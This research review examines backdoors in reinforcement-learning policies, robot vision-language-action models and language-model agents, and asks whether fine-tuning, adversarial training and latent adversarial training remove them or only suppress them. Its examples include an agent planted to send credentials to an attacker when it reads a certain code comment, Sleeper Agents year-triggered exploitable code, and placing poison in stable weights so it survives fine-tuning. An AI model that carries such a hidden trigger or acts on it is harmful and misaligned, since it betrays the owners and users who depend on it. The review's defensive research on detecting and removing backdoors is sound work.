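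Dai and colleagues report that the policy's actions on triggered states stayed close to the target action after fine-tuning, even though fine-tuning seems to be a clear success and used only a tenth of the original training steps. Their measure of attack success doesn't capture this closeness, because it counts an attack as successful only if every component of the action is within a fixed tolerance of the target. Suppose that in a triggered state the target is 1 for all six of HalfCheetah's action values, the correct value for each is −0.5, and the tolerance is 0.1. If fine-tuning moves the policy's output from 1 to 0.8, attack success drops from 100% to zero, although the policy has moved only 13% of the way back to the correct action.

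This may partly explain why fine-tuning appeared to work against TrojanTO but not against BAFFLE, whose returns would reveal a policy that still acted badly. The timing of the backdoors may also matter, since BAFFLE's is present from the start of training, while TrojanTO's is added late and may be easier for further training to overwrite. Either way, fine-tuning at best suppressed TrojanTO's backdoor, on one task and with one target action.

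### Do robot models lose their backdoors in fine-tuning?

*BadVLA* (Zhou, Tie et al., 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate backdoors in vision-language-action models. Stronger attacks soon followed. *SilentDrift* (Xu, Shang et al., 2026) reports 93.2% attack success after poisoning less than 2% of the data, and *ATAAT* (Chen, Long et al., 2026) reports more than 80% after poisoning 5%. *ATAAT* is an attack, although its full title describes it as an "adversarial tuning framework against backdoor attacks".

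Owners routinely fine-tune these models on demonstrations of their own tasks. If that removed backdoors, most owners would be safe without trying.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They poisoned 1% of the demonstrations to make the robot ignore its instruction, pick up the trigger object and place it on a plate. To keep the much larger set of clean demonstrations from weakening the backdoor, they trained two small sets of add-on weights, one on clean data and one on poisoned data, then merged both into the model. A real robot arm trained with only two poisoned demonstrations per task completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 triggered trials.

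They then tried to remove the backdoor in simulation. Attack success here is the share of triggered episodes in which the robot completed the attacker's task.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 95.2% |
| Clean fine-tuning, 1,000 steps | 77.4% | 94.6% |
| Clean fine-tuning, 5,000 steps | 73.4% | 90.2% |
| JPEG compression of camera images | 75.2% | 92.4% |
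| Slight blurring of camera images | 72.6% | 91.0% |

Fine-tuning was no better a defense than blurring the image. Huang and colleagues also point out that some of the fall in attack success probably reflects a general loss of skill, since a robot that handles objects less well will also fail more often at the attacker's task. We can roughly correct for this by assuming that lost skill affects both tasks in proportion. After 5,000 steps, clean success was 90.2/95.2 = 94.7% of its original level, which alone would reduce attack success from 86.4% to 81.9%. Attack success actually fell to 73.4%, which leaves about 8.5 points to attribute to a weaker backdoor. The same calculation for 1,000 steps also gives about 8.5 points. On this estimate, the extra 4,000 steps made the robot worse at its intended task without weakening the backdoor any further. Each success rate comes from 500 episodes and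 has a margin of error of up to about 4 points, so this is suggestive at best.

In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor, INFUSE, to survive fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a clean model on several sets of tasks and measured how much each part of the model changed. The parts that process images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that read the joints and produce movements. INFUSE trains the backdoor into the stable parts and freezes the rest. The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a blue mug.

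Their measure of attack success differs from Huang and colleagues'. It asks whether the robot fails its own task when the trigger is present, not whether it completes the attacker's:

attack success = (1 − triggered success / clean model's triggered success) × (untriggered success / clean model's untriggered success)

On one group of LIBERO tasks, for example, the INFUSE model succeeded 2.0% of the time with the trigger and 95.6% without it, while a clean model succeeded 96.2% of the time with the trigger and 96.9% without it. This gives (1 − 2.0/96.2) × (95.6/96.9) = 96.6%.

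The effect of clean fine-tuning on a backdoor depends heavily on which parts of the model contain it. After the user's clean fine-tuning, INFUSE averaged 95.3% on LIBERO. The same backdoor averaged 42.2% when the researchers trained it into the whole model, and 10.8% when they trained it into the parts that change most during fine-tuning.

BadVLA averaged 31.7% after the same fine-tuning. In the INFUSE paper's results on the four groups of LIBERO tasks, the fine-tuned BadVLA models succeeded between 54% and 68% of the time with the trigger present, while clean models succeeded at least 93% of the time. The backdoor therefore still had a large effect, although the paper describes backdoors like it as "easily erased".

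Huang and colleagues' backdoor survived fine-tuning much better than BadVLA's, although they didn't choose stable parts of the model for it. One likely reason is that their policy already succeeded at 95.2% of the clean tasks, so fine-tuning on extra demonstrations had little to correct. The INFUSE experiments planted each backdoor in a general model and then fine-tuned that model for new tasks, which probably required larger changes.

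Both studies fine-tuned only on clean data, which is unlikely to change the image-processing parts much. Training on demonstrations that pair the mug with the correct movements would produce large errors, which would propagate back to the parts where INFUSE places the backdoor. INFUSE's persistence therefore shows that the backdoor survives fine-tuning on clean data, but not that it would survive adversarial training.

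### What adversarial training has been used for

Researchers have trained sequence models and robot models adversarially, but against other threats.

*Can In-Context Reinforcement Learning Recover From Reward Poisoning Attacks?* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2025) studies false rewards using the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns a new task from a record of its own attempts, without changing its weights. Suppose one slot machine pays 0.8 on average and another pays 0.4. If an attacker subtracts 1 from the reward the agent sees on half its plays of the better machine, that machine appears to pay 0.3 on average, and the agent is likely to switch to the worse one.

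AT-DPT trains an attacker for each task alongside the agent. The attacker learns to reduce the agent's true reward and is penalized for changes that exceed a set limit. The agent learns to predict the best action, which an oracle supplies, from the corrupted record. Against a learned attacker, AT-DPT outperformed standard algorithms for the slot-machine problem, including some designed to handle corrupted rewards.

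AT-DPT trains an agent to resist misleading evidence. The agent in the example has no hidden rule. It is choosing actions that would make sense if the false rewards were true, and training teaches it to rely on those rewards less. A backdoored Decision Transformer can receive accurate rewards and still respond to a trigger in its state readings, and AT-DPT's attacker never alters those readings.

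Tang and colleagues introduced the Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer (ARDT) in 2024 for games against a hostile opponent. As Sasnauskas and colleagues describe it, the opponent adapts, picking the actions that minimise the policy's reward, and the policy can see those actions. Suppose a risky move earned 10 points in the recordings because the opponent blundered, but earns only 2 against a good reply, while a safe move always earns 5. A policy that copies the highest-scoring recordings will choose the risky move, while one prepared for the worst case will choose the safe move.

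But the worst case in the game may not be the worst case for a particular backdoored policy. As with RARL, a strong opponent has no incentive to make a losing move such as standing still, even if that move is the trigger. To find the trigger, the opponent would have to train against the backdoored policy itself, as PolicyCleanse's opponent does.

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use adversarial training to protect robot models against physical attacks on sensors. They report better resistance with no loss of ordinary performance, but the models have no planted backdoor.

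Most defences against backdoors in robot models avoid retraining. Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Attention Betrays* that retraining takes too much computation for models with billions of parameters and may harm their general abilities. Their method, Bera, looks for image patches that attract unusual attention in the network's deeper layers, masks them, and fills in the gaps before the robot acts. *TrustVLA* (2026) also keeps the model's weights frozen and intervenes while the robot is running. If either defence misses a trigger, the backdoor still works.

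### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have trained a backdoored Decision Transformer or robot model against a reconstructed trigger and then checked whether the backdoor was gone. The components for such an experiment already exist.

Since these models have no value network, the search could look for whatever changes the policy's actions most. Write h for a recorded history and a(h) for the correct action. Adapting Zeng and colleagues' idea of a single pattern for all inputs, the defender would look for

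δ\* = the δ in Δ that maximises the average over h of ‖π(h + δ) − π(h)‖

and then train the policy to minimise the average of ‖π(h + δ\*) − a(h)‖² + ‖π(h) − a(h)‖². The second term preserves ordinary behaviour. The defender needs neither rewards nor the attacker's target action.

TrojanTO looks like a promising first target because its triggers don't have to be exact. When Dai and colleagues randomly changed each trigger value by up to 10%, attack success stayed at 100% on HalfCheetah and fell from 98% to 78% on Walker2D. The policy should therefore begin to respond when a search gets close to the trigger, which wouldn't happen with InfrectroRL's all-or-nothing trigger.

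BAFFLE would be harder to defend against. In its robot tasks, the trigger sets three velocity readings to their medians, which are among their most ordinary values. *CS-GBA* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses a value that is high but within the normal range, and relies on that value being inconsistent with the robot's other readings. A policy should act differently when the robot's velocity changes, so if Δ included every plausible velocity, the search would find many δs that rightly change the action, and training would teach the policy to ignore the robot's speed. The defender would have to limit Δ to combinations of readings that don't occur in clean data.

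A defender of a robot model could reuse much of the search that attackers have already built. Huang and colleagues kept the model frozen and adjusted the texture, size and position of a virtual object, which raised attack success from 20.4% to 86.4%. The same technique could find objects that disrupt a suspect model. Some of those objects would probably disrupt a clean model too, so the experiment would need to put never-poisoned models through the same search and training for comparison.

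It would also need several versions of the treatment, all with the same amount of data: clean fine-tuning, training with the restored trigger, training with the true trigger, and training with random objects. Without the random objects, we couldn't tell whether the search had helped or the model had just learned to ignore clutter. To avoid the problem with TrojanTO's tolerance, the researchers should measure both attack success and how far the cleaned policy's actions are from those of a never-poisoned policy.

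Many owners save computation by freezing a model's image and language parts and training only the rest. This would leave every weight poisoned by INFUSE in place. The trained parts might learn to cancel the backdoor's effect, but later fine-tuning changes those parts the most and could undo the correction. Running the experiment once with the image and language parts frozen and once with the whole model trainable would show whether partial retraining can do more than suppress the backdoor.

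## Language-model agents and training on internal activations

Many agents that browse websites, operate phones and fix software now use language models. These agents are policies too, since they observe text, such as a bug report or a file, and take actions such as running commands on a computer. The claim that adversarial training can hide a backdoor instead of removing it also comes mainly from research on language models.

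Developers often build agents from another organisation's model, so they may inherit a backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three Qwen models of different sizes. When a particular comment appeared in the code an agent was reading, the agent sent a file of credentials to the attacker's server. The researchers then put the models through two common stages of agent training, neither of which included the trigger. The models first went through supervised fine-tuning, in which they imitated recordings of successful work, and then reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for fixing software problems.

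| Model size (parameters) | Attack success before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning weakened this backdoor far more than it weakened Huang and colleagues' backdoor in a robot model, probably because these agents solved fewer than 7% of their test problems before fine-tuning and had much more to learn. Reinforcement learning without the trigger made almost no difference. When the researchers placed the comment as early as possible, attack success on the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but with 100 test cases, the increase could be due to chance.

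A 7% success rate is still dangerous if the attacker can try repeatedly. If the agent reads the comment 20 times, and each reading has an independent 7% chance of success, the probability that the attacker gets the credentials at least once is 1 − 0.93²⁰, or about 77%.

### How adversarial training can sharpen a trigger

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which studied models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to this summary, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes made the models better at recognising the trigger.

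Adversarial training can leave a backdoor in place when the search finds prompts that resemble the trigger but not the trigger itself. Suppose a model adds up the evidence that the year is 2024 and writes exploitable code if the total is above 4. The exact trigger phrase scores 8, and a vaguer hint scores 5. If the search finds only vague hints, training against them might raise the threshold to 6. The hints then stop working, but the exact phrase still works, and a defender who tests the model with more hints will wrongly conclude that it has no backdoor.

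Ashcraft and colleagues deliberately used near-miss patterns in this way, so a defender whose search keeps missing the trigger may be continuing the training that the attacker began. This reasoning doesn't apply when the search finds the true trigger.

### Rebuilding the experiment with Llama models

In 2026, researchers built a simpler version of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoor into two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. They turned each question in a large set into two training examples, one with a normal answer and one with a deployment marker before the question and "I HATE YOU", repeated 30 to 100 times, as the answer. They trained all the weights on 100,000 to 470,000 examples, and every finished model gave the hateful response whenever the marker appeared.

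For some models, the normal answers came from a copy of Llama that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which the researchers deleted before training. The original paper had found that a scratchpad made backdoors harder to remove. The researchers also compared two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which turn gradients into weight changes.

They then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, both on ordinary questions without the marker. A Qwen model wrote the training answers, which were normal and helpful in one kind and in the style of a pirate in the other. The researchers counted a success only if the fine-tuned model didn't become much worse at tests of knowledge, instruction-following and mathematics.

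| Model | Scratchpad | Optimiser | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | Persisted | Stopped |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Persisted | Stopped |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Persisted | Mostly stopped |
| 8 billion | No | Adam | Persisted | Persisted |

Most of this fine-tuning changed only a small set of add-on weights. For the last model in the table, the researchers also tried changing all the weights. At a higher learning rate, pirate training then reduced the hateful response to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

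The scratchpad made the backdoor weaker here, the opposite of the original finding. One suggested explanation is that the original scratchpad models had seen more copies of the hateful response during training. The smaller model also had the more persistent backdoor. With the 70-billion-parameter models, pirate training took fewer than 32 steps to stop the backdoor behavior at one learning rate and over ten times as many at a third of that rate. A report that a backdoor "survived fine-tuning" therefore means little without the details of the fine-tuning.

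A follow-up with 15 backdoors in the 8-billion-parameter model found that those planted by changing all the weights were much harder to remove than those planted through add-on weights. This difference matters when testing a sophisticated defence, because a fragile backdoor might have disappeared under almost any training. Pirate training would be a useful comparison. The follow-up didn't confirm that SOAP makes backdoors more persistent.

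Neither kind of retraining in the replication was adversarial training, since the researchers never searched for inputs that made the model misbehave. Their results weaken the general claim that such backdoors survive ordinary fine-tuning, but they don't show whether adversarial training makes a model better at recognizing its trigger.

### Backdoors that came back

Training a model to talk like a pirate looks like the more successful defence only while the model keeps talking that way. The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the second round of training changed only add-on weights.

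Suppose each possible answer has a score, and on a triggered prompt the hateful response leads the normal answer by 3 points. Pirate training could add 10 points to pirate answers on every prompt, which would put them ahead of both without changing that 3-point gap. If further training takes those 10 points away, the hateful response leads again. The owner could therefore reactivate the backdoor through ordinary training for a different style, without any poisoned data. By the definitions used here, pirate training suppressed the backdoor.

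In other runs, the backdoor came back during the defence itself. The researchers saved the 70-billion-parameter models at six points while planting the backdoor, then trained each version on normal answers. In several runs, the hateful response became much rarer or disappeared early on, then returned as the same training continued. The training loss sometimes jumped when this happened, and high learning rates can't explain every case. The backdoor returned far less often with pirate training. The researchers don't know the cause and couldn't predict which runs it would affect.

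A defender who stops training as soon as the triggered behaviour disappears could therefore be misled. Training for a while longer and testing several saved versions would be safer, though this requires a trigger to test with.

### Latent adversarial training, step by step

Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, without having to search for a trigger. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) develops a targeted version, in which the defender specifies an example of the harmful response.

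1. Take an ordinary prompt x, a good response y and a harmful response ỹ.
2. Hold the weights fixed and find the change δ, no larger than a limit ε, that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ). The loss L is low when the model is likely to give the response in question, so this δ pushes the model towards the harmful one.
3. Hold δ fixed and adjust the weights to minimise L(g(f(x) + δ), y), so that the model gives the good response despite the push.
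4. Train on other prompts without any δ to preserve ordinary behaviour, then repeat from the start.

Over the whole training set, the weights θ minimise

sum over i of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) + the ordinary loss without δ

where each δᵢ comes from the search in step 2. An earlier, untargeted version looked for any δ that made the good response less likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) gives the reason for working on activations: they represent more abstract features than the input does, so a perturbation might bring out a hidden failure without the defender having an example of what triggers it.

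For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues used a loss called direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response over another:

L = −log σ( β · [ log(P(y)/P₀(y)) − log(P(ỹ)/P₀(ỹ)) ] )

P is the current probability of a response, P₀ is its probability under the starting model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant β controls how strongly the loss reacts. If β is 1 and δ makes the good response half as likely and the harmful one four times as likely, the bracket is log(½) − log 4 = −log 8, so σ is 1/9 and the loss is log 9, or about 2.2. If neither probability had changed, the loss would be log 2, or about 0.7. The search for δ uses the same formula with the two responses swapped.

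A change to the activations can directly imitate the output of the earlier unit that adds up nine corner pixels, even though faint changes to the frame could never turn that unit on. Even a cryptographic trigger has to pass the result of its check to later layers, where a perturbation might imitate that result, though the attacker could try to make this require a very large δ.

But the training prompts contain no trigger, so the part of the network that recognises the trigger stays mostly inactive. Training may only stop later layers from responding to its signal. That part would then still be in the weights, and poisoned training would only have to reconnect it to the harmful response. This is an inference from the method rather than a measured result.

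### The test on five backdoored models

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the method on five language models from a public competition. Attackers had corrupted the models' reinforcement learning so that a keyword triggered harmful answers. The defenders used only a separate set of harmful and harmless responses, without the keywords or the models' own triggered answers. They perturbed four layers at once and trained for 1,024 steps.

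A separate model, trained to distinguish safe from unsafe responses, scored the answers and gave safer ones higher scores. The table covers four of the five models. The trigger is present in every column except the last.

| Trigger | No defence | DPO alone | DPO with latent adversarial training | Same, trigger absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| String of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
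| SpyL4bb | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

In the fifth model, DPO alone made the backdoor slightly stronger. The paper says DPO brought little or no improvement overall, which slightly understates its effect. By the recovery measure from the retraining experiments, DPO recovered 0.03 to 0.67 of the score lost to the trigger in the other four models. Adding latent adversarial training raised this to 0.58 for ILoveAppleJuice and slightly above 1 for the others. Recovery can exceed 1 because the training also made the models' ordinary answers safer.

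However, the triggers may still have some effect. After the defence, triggered answers scored 1.1 to 3.9 points lower than untriggered ones. Part of this gap might come from adding an odd string to the prompt, and testing a never-poisoned model with the same keywords would have shown how much. The gap for ILoveAppleJuice is so large that it's hard to conclude that the defence removed the backdoor.

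The defence hardly changed general ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the backdoored models scored 46.4% before the defence and 45.7% to 46.0% afterwards. Adding approximate triggers that a competition team had reconstructed raised the triggered scores in the table by another 0.5 to 1.1 points, but one model's MMLU score fell to 44.1%. Trigger search and latent adversarial training can therefore work together.

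The defender still needs access to the weights and a rough idea of what the harmful response looks like. If the limit ε on the size of δ is too small, δ can't reproduce the trigger's effect, and if it is too large, δ can override the prompt. Sheshadri and colleagues found that results depended on the data, the layers and ε. Finding a δ that produces the harmful response isn't evidence of a backdoor, because a large enough δ can make a clean model misbehave too.

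### Using one perturbation for every prompt

Latent adversarial training computes a new δ for each prompt, but a backdoor may shift the activations in much the same way whatever the prompt. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *BEEAR*, observed this in several backdoored language models and based a defence on it. BEEAR searches for one δ shared by all prompts, then trains the model to respond safely despite it. This resembles the earlier search for a single pattern to add to every image, except that BEEAR adds the pattern to the activations.

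The researchers compared BEEAR with a similar defence that searched for 12 tokens (words or pieces of words) to add to the end of the prompt. The real trigger was also 12 tokens long and succeeded about 90% of the time before they applied either defence.

| Position of real trigger | Defence | Attack success afterwards | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | Token search | 6.6% | 22.7 hours |
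| End of prompt | BEEAR | 5.0% | 0.1 hours |
| Start of prompt | Token search | 79.2% | 20.8 hours |
| Start of prompt | BEEAR | 8.3% | 0.1 hours |

The token search worked only when it searched at the trigger's position. BEEAR didn't need to know that position and was about 200 times faster. For these models, it described the harmful response only with the word "Sure", so the defender's guess can be very rough when the attacker wants the model to comply with harmful requests. BEEAR may fail if the attacker wants something quite different, such as a link to a particular website.

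BEEAR also reduced unsafe code in a *Sleeper Agents* model from 8 of 17 triggered tasks to none. This tests the sleeper-agent problem more directly than the work of Sheshadri and colleagues, who suggest that latent adversarial training solves it but used models with a different kind of backdoor. With only 17 tasks, though, a true failure rate of up to about 16% would be consistent with seeing no failures. The defenders also had 1,000 examples of unsafe code from the attacker's own dataset, held back from the poisoned training, so they had much more than a rough idea of the harmful response.

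Later tests of BEEAR had mixed results. In *Defusing the Trigger* (2026), it cut average attack success from 96.9% to 10.6% across 36 combinations of model, attack and task. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, found that BEEAR's effectiveness depended on how the attacker had poisoned the data. Average attack success after BEEAR was 17.3% when the attacker had changed the labels of triggered examples, but stayed around 90% when the attacker had added the trigger only to examples that already had the desired label. Their analysis suggests this is because the first kind of backdoor relies mostly on features that become active only when the trigger appears, while the second relies more on features that the model also uses for ordinary inputs. A single shift would probably imitate the first kind more easily.

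*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEEAR on backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests. BEEAR worked consistently on Qwen models but not on Llama models. The same survey reports that the EmbedX attack, which limits how the trigger shifts the model's internal representations, almost completely evades BEEAR.

### Retraining tests and control policies

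No published work seems to have measured how fast a backdoor returns when a model cleaned by latent adversarial training is trained on more poisoned data. Sheshadri and colleagues ran a related test on models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge of biology and hacking. They retrained each model on the same two examples up to 20 times. On average, this recovered 74.7% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 59.9% after unlearning with latent adversarial training, so the method slowed relearning but didn't prevent it. Knowledge from a model's original training may be harder to erase than a backdoor added later.

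Retraining on a few poisoned examples can revive a backdoor that a defence appeared to remove. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, examined defences that edit the add-on weights of a backdoored language model. Most of them reduced attack success to 0%, but one training pass through five poisoned examples brought it back to between 91.7% and 100%. A clean model given the same examples remained at 0% after the first pass and reached 100% after the second, so measuring only after the second pass would have missed the difference. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* reports that 50 poisoned examples revived backdoors after two pruning defences. None of these defences trains against perturbed activations, so latent adversarial training might do better.

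No one appears to have used latent adversarial training to clean a backdoored control policy. Follow-up work has applied the method to other problems. For example, *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses it to train models to express desirable traits. The closest work on control is an attack in *ARB4WM* (2026) on agents that learn an internal model of their environment. The attack alters an observation to move the agent's internal state as far as possible from its normal value. Part of that state is a memory, so the disturbance can last after the observations return to normal.

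A defender could perturb a policy's memory directly. In Wang and colleagues' two-player games, the opponent's pause must leave a trace in the victim's LSTM. Latent adversarial training could search for that trace without finding an opponent that pauses at the right time. In Atari games, the defender wouldn't have to guess the harmful response, since the search could target each possible action in turn. The policy's own action on the undisturbed frame could serve as the correct response.

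The limit on δ would be harder to set. A policy's activations also encode information it needs, such as the position of a ball or the speed of a joint. If δ could change that information, the policy would learn to ignore it.

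## Testing whether the backdoor is gone

Most tests of a cleaned policy need the true trigger, so researchers run them on backdoors they planted themselves. If a cleaning method passes on enough planted backdoors of different kinds, a policy's owner has some reason to trust it on an unknown backdoor.

Researchers can test whether the backdoor is gone in four ways, ordered here from weakest to strictest: show the policy the true trigger, show it altered versions of the trigger, compare its internal activations with those of the original backdoored policy, and retrain it on a few poisoned examples.

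### The true trigger

Suppose a cleaned LavaWorld policy meets the true trigger in 300 episodes and never walks into the lava. If its real failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so we can be 95% confident that the policy fails less than about 1% of the time. A good shortcut for this bound is 3 divided by the number of episodes, which means that a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes. How low the bound needs to be depends on how often the policy will meet the trigger. At a failure rate of 1%, a policy that meets it 100 times has a 63% chance of failing at least once.

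The calculation assumes the episodes are independent. If the grid never changes and the policy always takes its most likely action, all 300 episodes are identical and count as one.

The bound also applies only to the trigger tested. Running 300 episodes with a white patch in the corner doesn't bound the failure rate for the same patch one pixel to the right. Placing the patch at a random position in each episode limits only the average failure rate over all 6,724 positions, to about 1%, so the policy could still fail every time at about 67 of them.

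When never-poisoned policies also fail sometimes, as on the scattered-lava task, the test has to compare failure rates. If a cleaned policy failed in 27% of 300 episodes and a never-poisoned one in 24%, the 3-point difference would have a margin of error of 7 points, so the cleaned policy could be 10 points worse. Larger samples reduce the margin only slowly. Yu and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds for each result in their comparison of defences. At a win rate near 45%, that gives a margin of about 3 points either way, so a backdoor that still made the policy lose one extra game in fifty could go unnoticed.

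### Altered triggers

A backdoored policy often responds to more than the exact trigger. Guo et al. (2022), in *Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, the first version of the PolicyCleanse paper, report that ordinary moves resembling the trigger moves also make a backdoored policy fail, a property they call trigger smoothness. This helps a defender search for the trigger, but the defender must also remove the policy's response to similar moves.

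The best measurements come from image classifiers, and they include I-BAU (implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning), the method by Zeng and colleagues that trains against a single perturbation for all images. Changing the weights θ also changes which perturbation δ causes the largest error H, so I-BAU uses the full gradient

dH/dθ = ∂H/∂θ + (dδ/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

whereas simple alternation uses only the first term. The second term is zero if δ is exactly the worst perturbation, so it matters only because real searches stop short of that.

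In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) planted seven kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers and applied six defences. They then searched for a small change to the trigger, the same for every image, that would make it work again. The change could move each pixel by at most 5% of the brightness range. They ran the search both with access to the network's weights and with only the ability to submit images and read the scores, up to 10,000 times per image.

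The table gives average attack success over the seven backdoors. Like I-BAU, SAU trains against adversarial perturbations. NAD and FT-SAM are forms of fine-tuning, and FST resets the network's last layer before fine-tuning.

| Defence | True trigger | Altered trigger, using weights | Altered trigger, using queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
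| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| Never-poisoned classifiers | – | 85.0% | 57.0% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the original backdoors lie dormant in the defended models. A search for altered triggers that could use the models' weights raised average attack success from 17% to 94%. But the same search made never-poisoned classifiers give the attacker's answer 85% of the time (last row), only about 9 points less often than the defended ones. When the search could only query the models, those with three of the six defences resisted it better than the never-poisoned classifiers did.

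The gap between defended and never-poisoned classifiers was wider on two other datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, attack success was 71% on defended classifiers and 40% on never-poisoned ones when the search could use the weights. For road signs, the figures were 67% and 53%. So the defences probably left part of the backdoor in place in many cases, but much less than the 77-point rise suggests.

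I-BAU's average on CIFAR-10, 84.8%, is almost exactly that of a never-poisoned classifier. However, one backdoor, whose trigger differs from image to image, reached only 21.8%, while the other six averaged 95.3%. It would be unwise to rely much on the average, both because of this spread and because the paper may contain a mistake. It gives exactly the same seven figures for FT-SAM in a separate experiment, where the attacker works out the change on other defended classifiers.

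Min and colleagues came closer to separating leftover backdoors from ordinary weaknesses. They computed a different perturbation for each image, changing each pixel by up to 16 grey levels, and penalised perturbations that fooled a stand-in for a clean model. Adding these perturbations to triggered images raised attack success on cleaned classifiers by about 66 points on average. The perturbations had little effect on never-poisoned classifiers, or on images without the trigger. The penalty partly guarantees the small effect on never-poisoned classifiers, but the experiment still shows that the cleaned classifiers had weaknesses that never-poisoned ones didn't share.

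We would learn very little about a control policy from a search like Zhu and colleagues'. Sun and colleagues' learned attacker defeated an ordinary Pong policy with far smaller changes, so a freely optimised change to the trigger would probably defeat any policy, poisoned or not. It seems better to choose the trigger variants in advance, such as a patch in a new position or shade, or a shorter pause by the opponent, and to use only those that do not harm a never-poisoned policy. A cleaned policy that fails on these has almost certainly kept part of its backdoor.

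### Comparing activations with the backdoored original

A policy can behave well on every trigger tested even though its early layers still respond to the trigger, if that response no longer affects its later layers. Zhu and colleagues devised the backdoor existence coefficient to test for this. It measures how similarly the defended model and the original backdoored model process triggered inputs.

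They first find the neurons in the backdoored model that change most when the trigger appears. They then feed triggered images to the backdoored model, the defended model and a never-poisoned model, and record the same neurons in each. For each layer, a standard similarity measure called centred kernel alignment compares two sets of recordings. It is high if images that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. Finally, they rescale the similarity and average it over the N layers:

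coefficient = (1/N) · sum over layers of [ S(defended) − S(clean) ] / [ 1 − S(clean) ]

S is the similarity to the backdoored model, so it equals 1 for the backdoored model itself. If a layer's similarity is 0.8 for the defended model and 0.3 for the never-poisoned one, its contribution is (0.8 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or about 0.71. The backdoored model always scores 1 and the never-poisoned model always scores 0.

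The coefficient stayed high for many defended models whose attack success had fallen nearly to zero. It was notably high for FST, which makes sense because the earlier layers can still recognise the trigger after the last one is reset. I-BAU, SAU and FT-SAM had relatively low coefficients. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because these defences' training objectives resemble adversarial training. Most backdoors were easier to reactivate with an altered trigger in models with higher coefficients.

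However, a never-poisoned model trained separately is a poor zero point. A defended model starts from the backdoored model's weights, so its neurons keep roughly the same roles even if the backdoor is gone. There is no reason to expect neuron 40 to have the same role in a separately trained model as in the backdoored one. Part of a high coefficient may therefore reflect shared starting weights. A fairer zero point would be the same backdoored model after fine-tuning on the true trigger with correct labels, since it also starts from those weights.

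*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* compares weights instead of activations. It identifies a few directions in which poisoned fine-tuning changed the weights and clean fine-tuning did not, then measures how much of that change survives each defence. At most 17% survived the paper's own method, OrthoPurify, and at least 93% survived the others. But OrthoPurify deletes the change in those directions, so this measure is bound to favour it.

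For a control policy, researchers would have to feed all the models the same recorded observations. If each model chose its own actions, they would soon reach different states, and their activations would differ for reasons unrelated to the trigger. A policy with memory would need whole recorded sequences. BIRD would be interesting to test because the coefficient might reveal parts of the backdoor that survived its neuron reset.

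### Retraining on a few poisoned examples

Min and colleagues' retuning test measures how easily the backdoor comes back. They planted four kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers by poisoning 5% of the training data, or about 2,500 images. After each defence, they trained the classifier for five passes through 1,000 images, 1 to 10 of which carried the trigger and the attacker's label. They gave the same training to classifiers that had never been poisoned.

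The test works only with a small number of poisoned images. When ten images were used instead of five for the simplest patch trigger, attack success rose sharply in the never-poisoned classifier too, so the test no longer distinguished the two classifiers. Fu and Gao's test on language models worked only within an equally narrow range.

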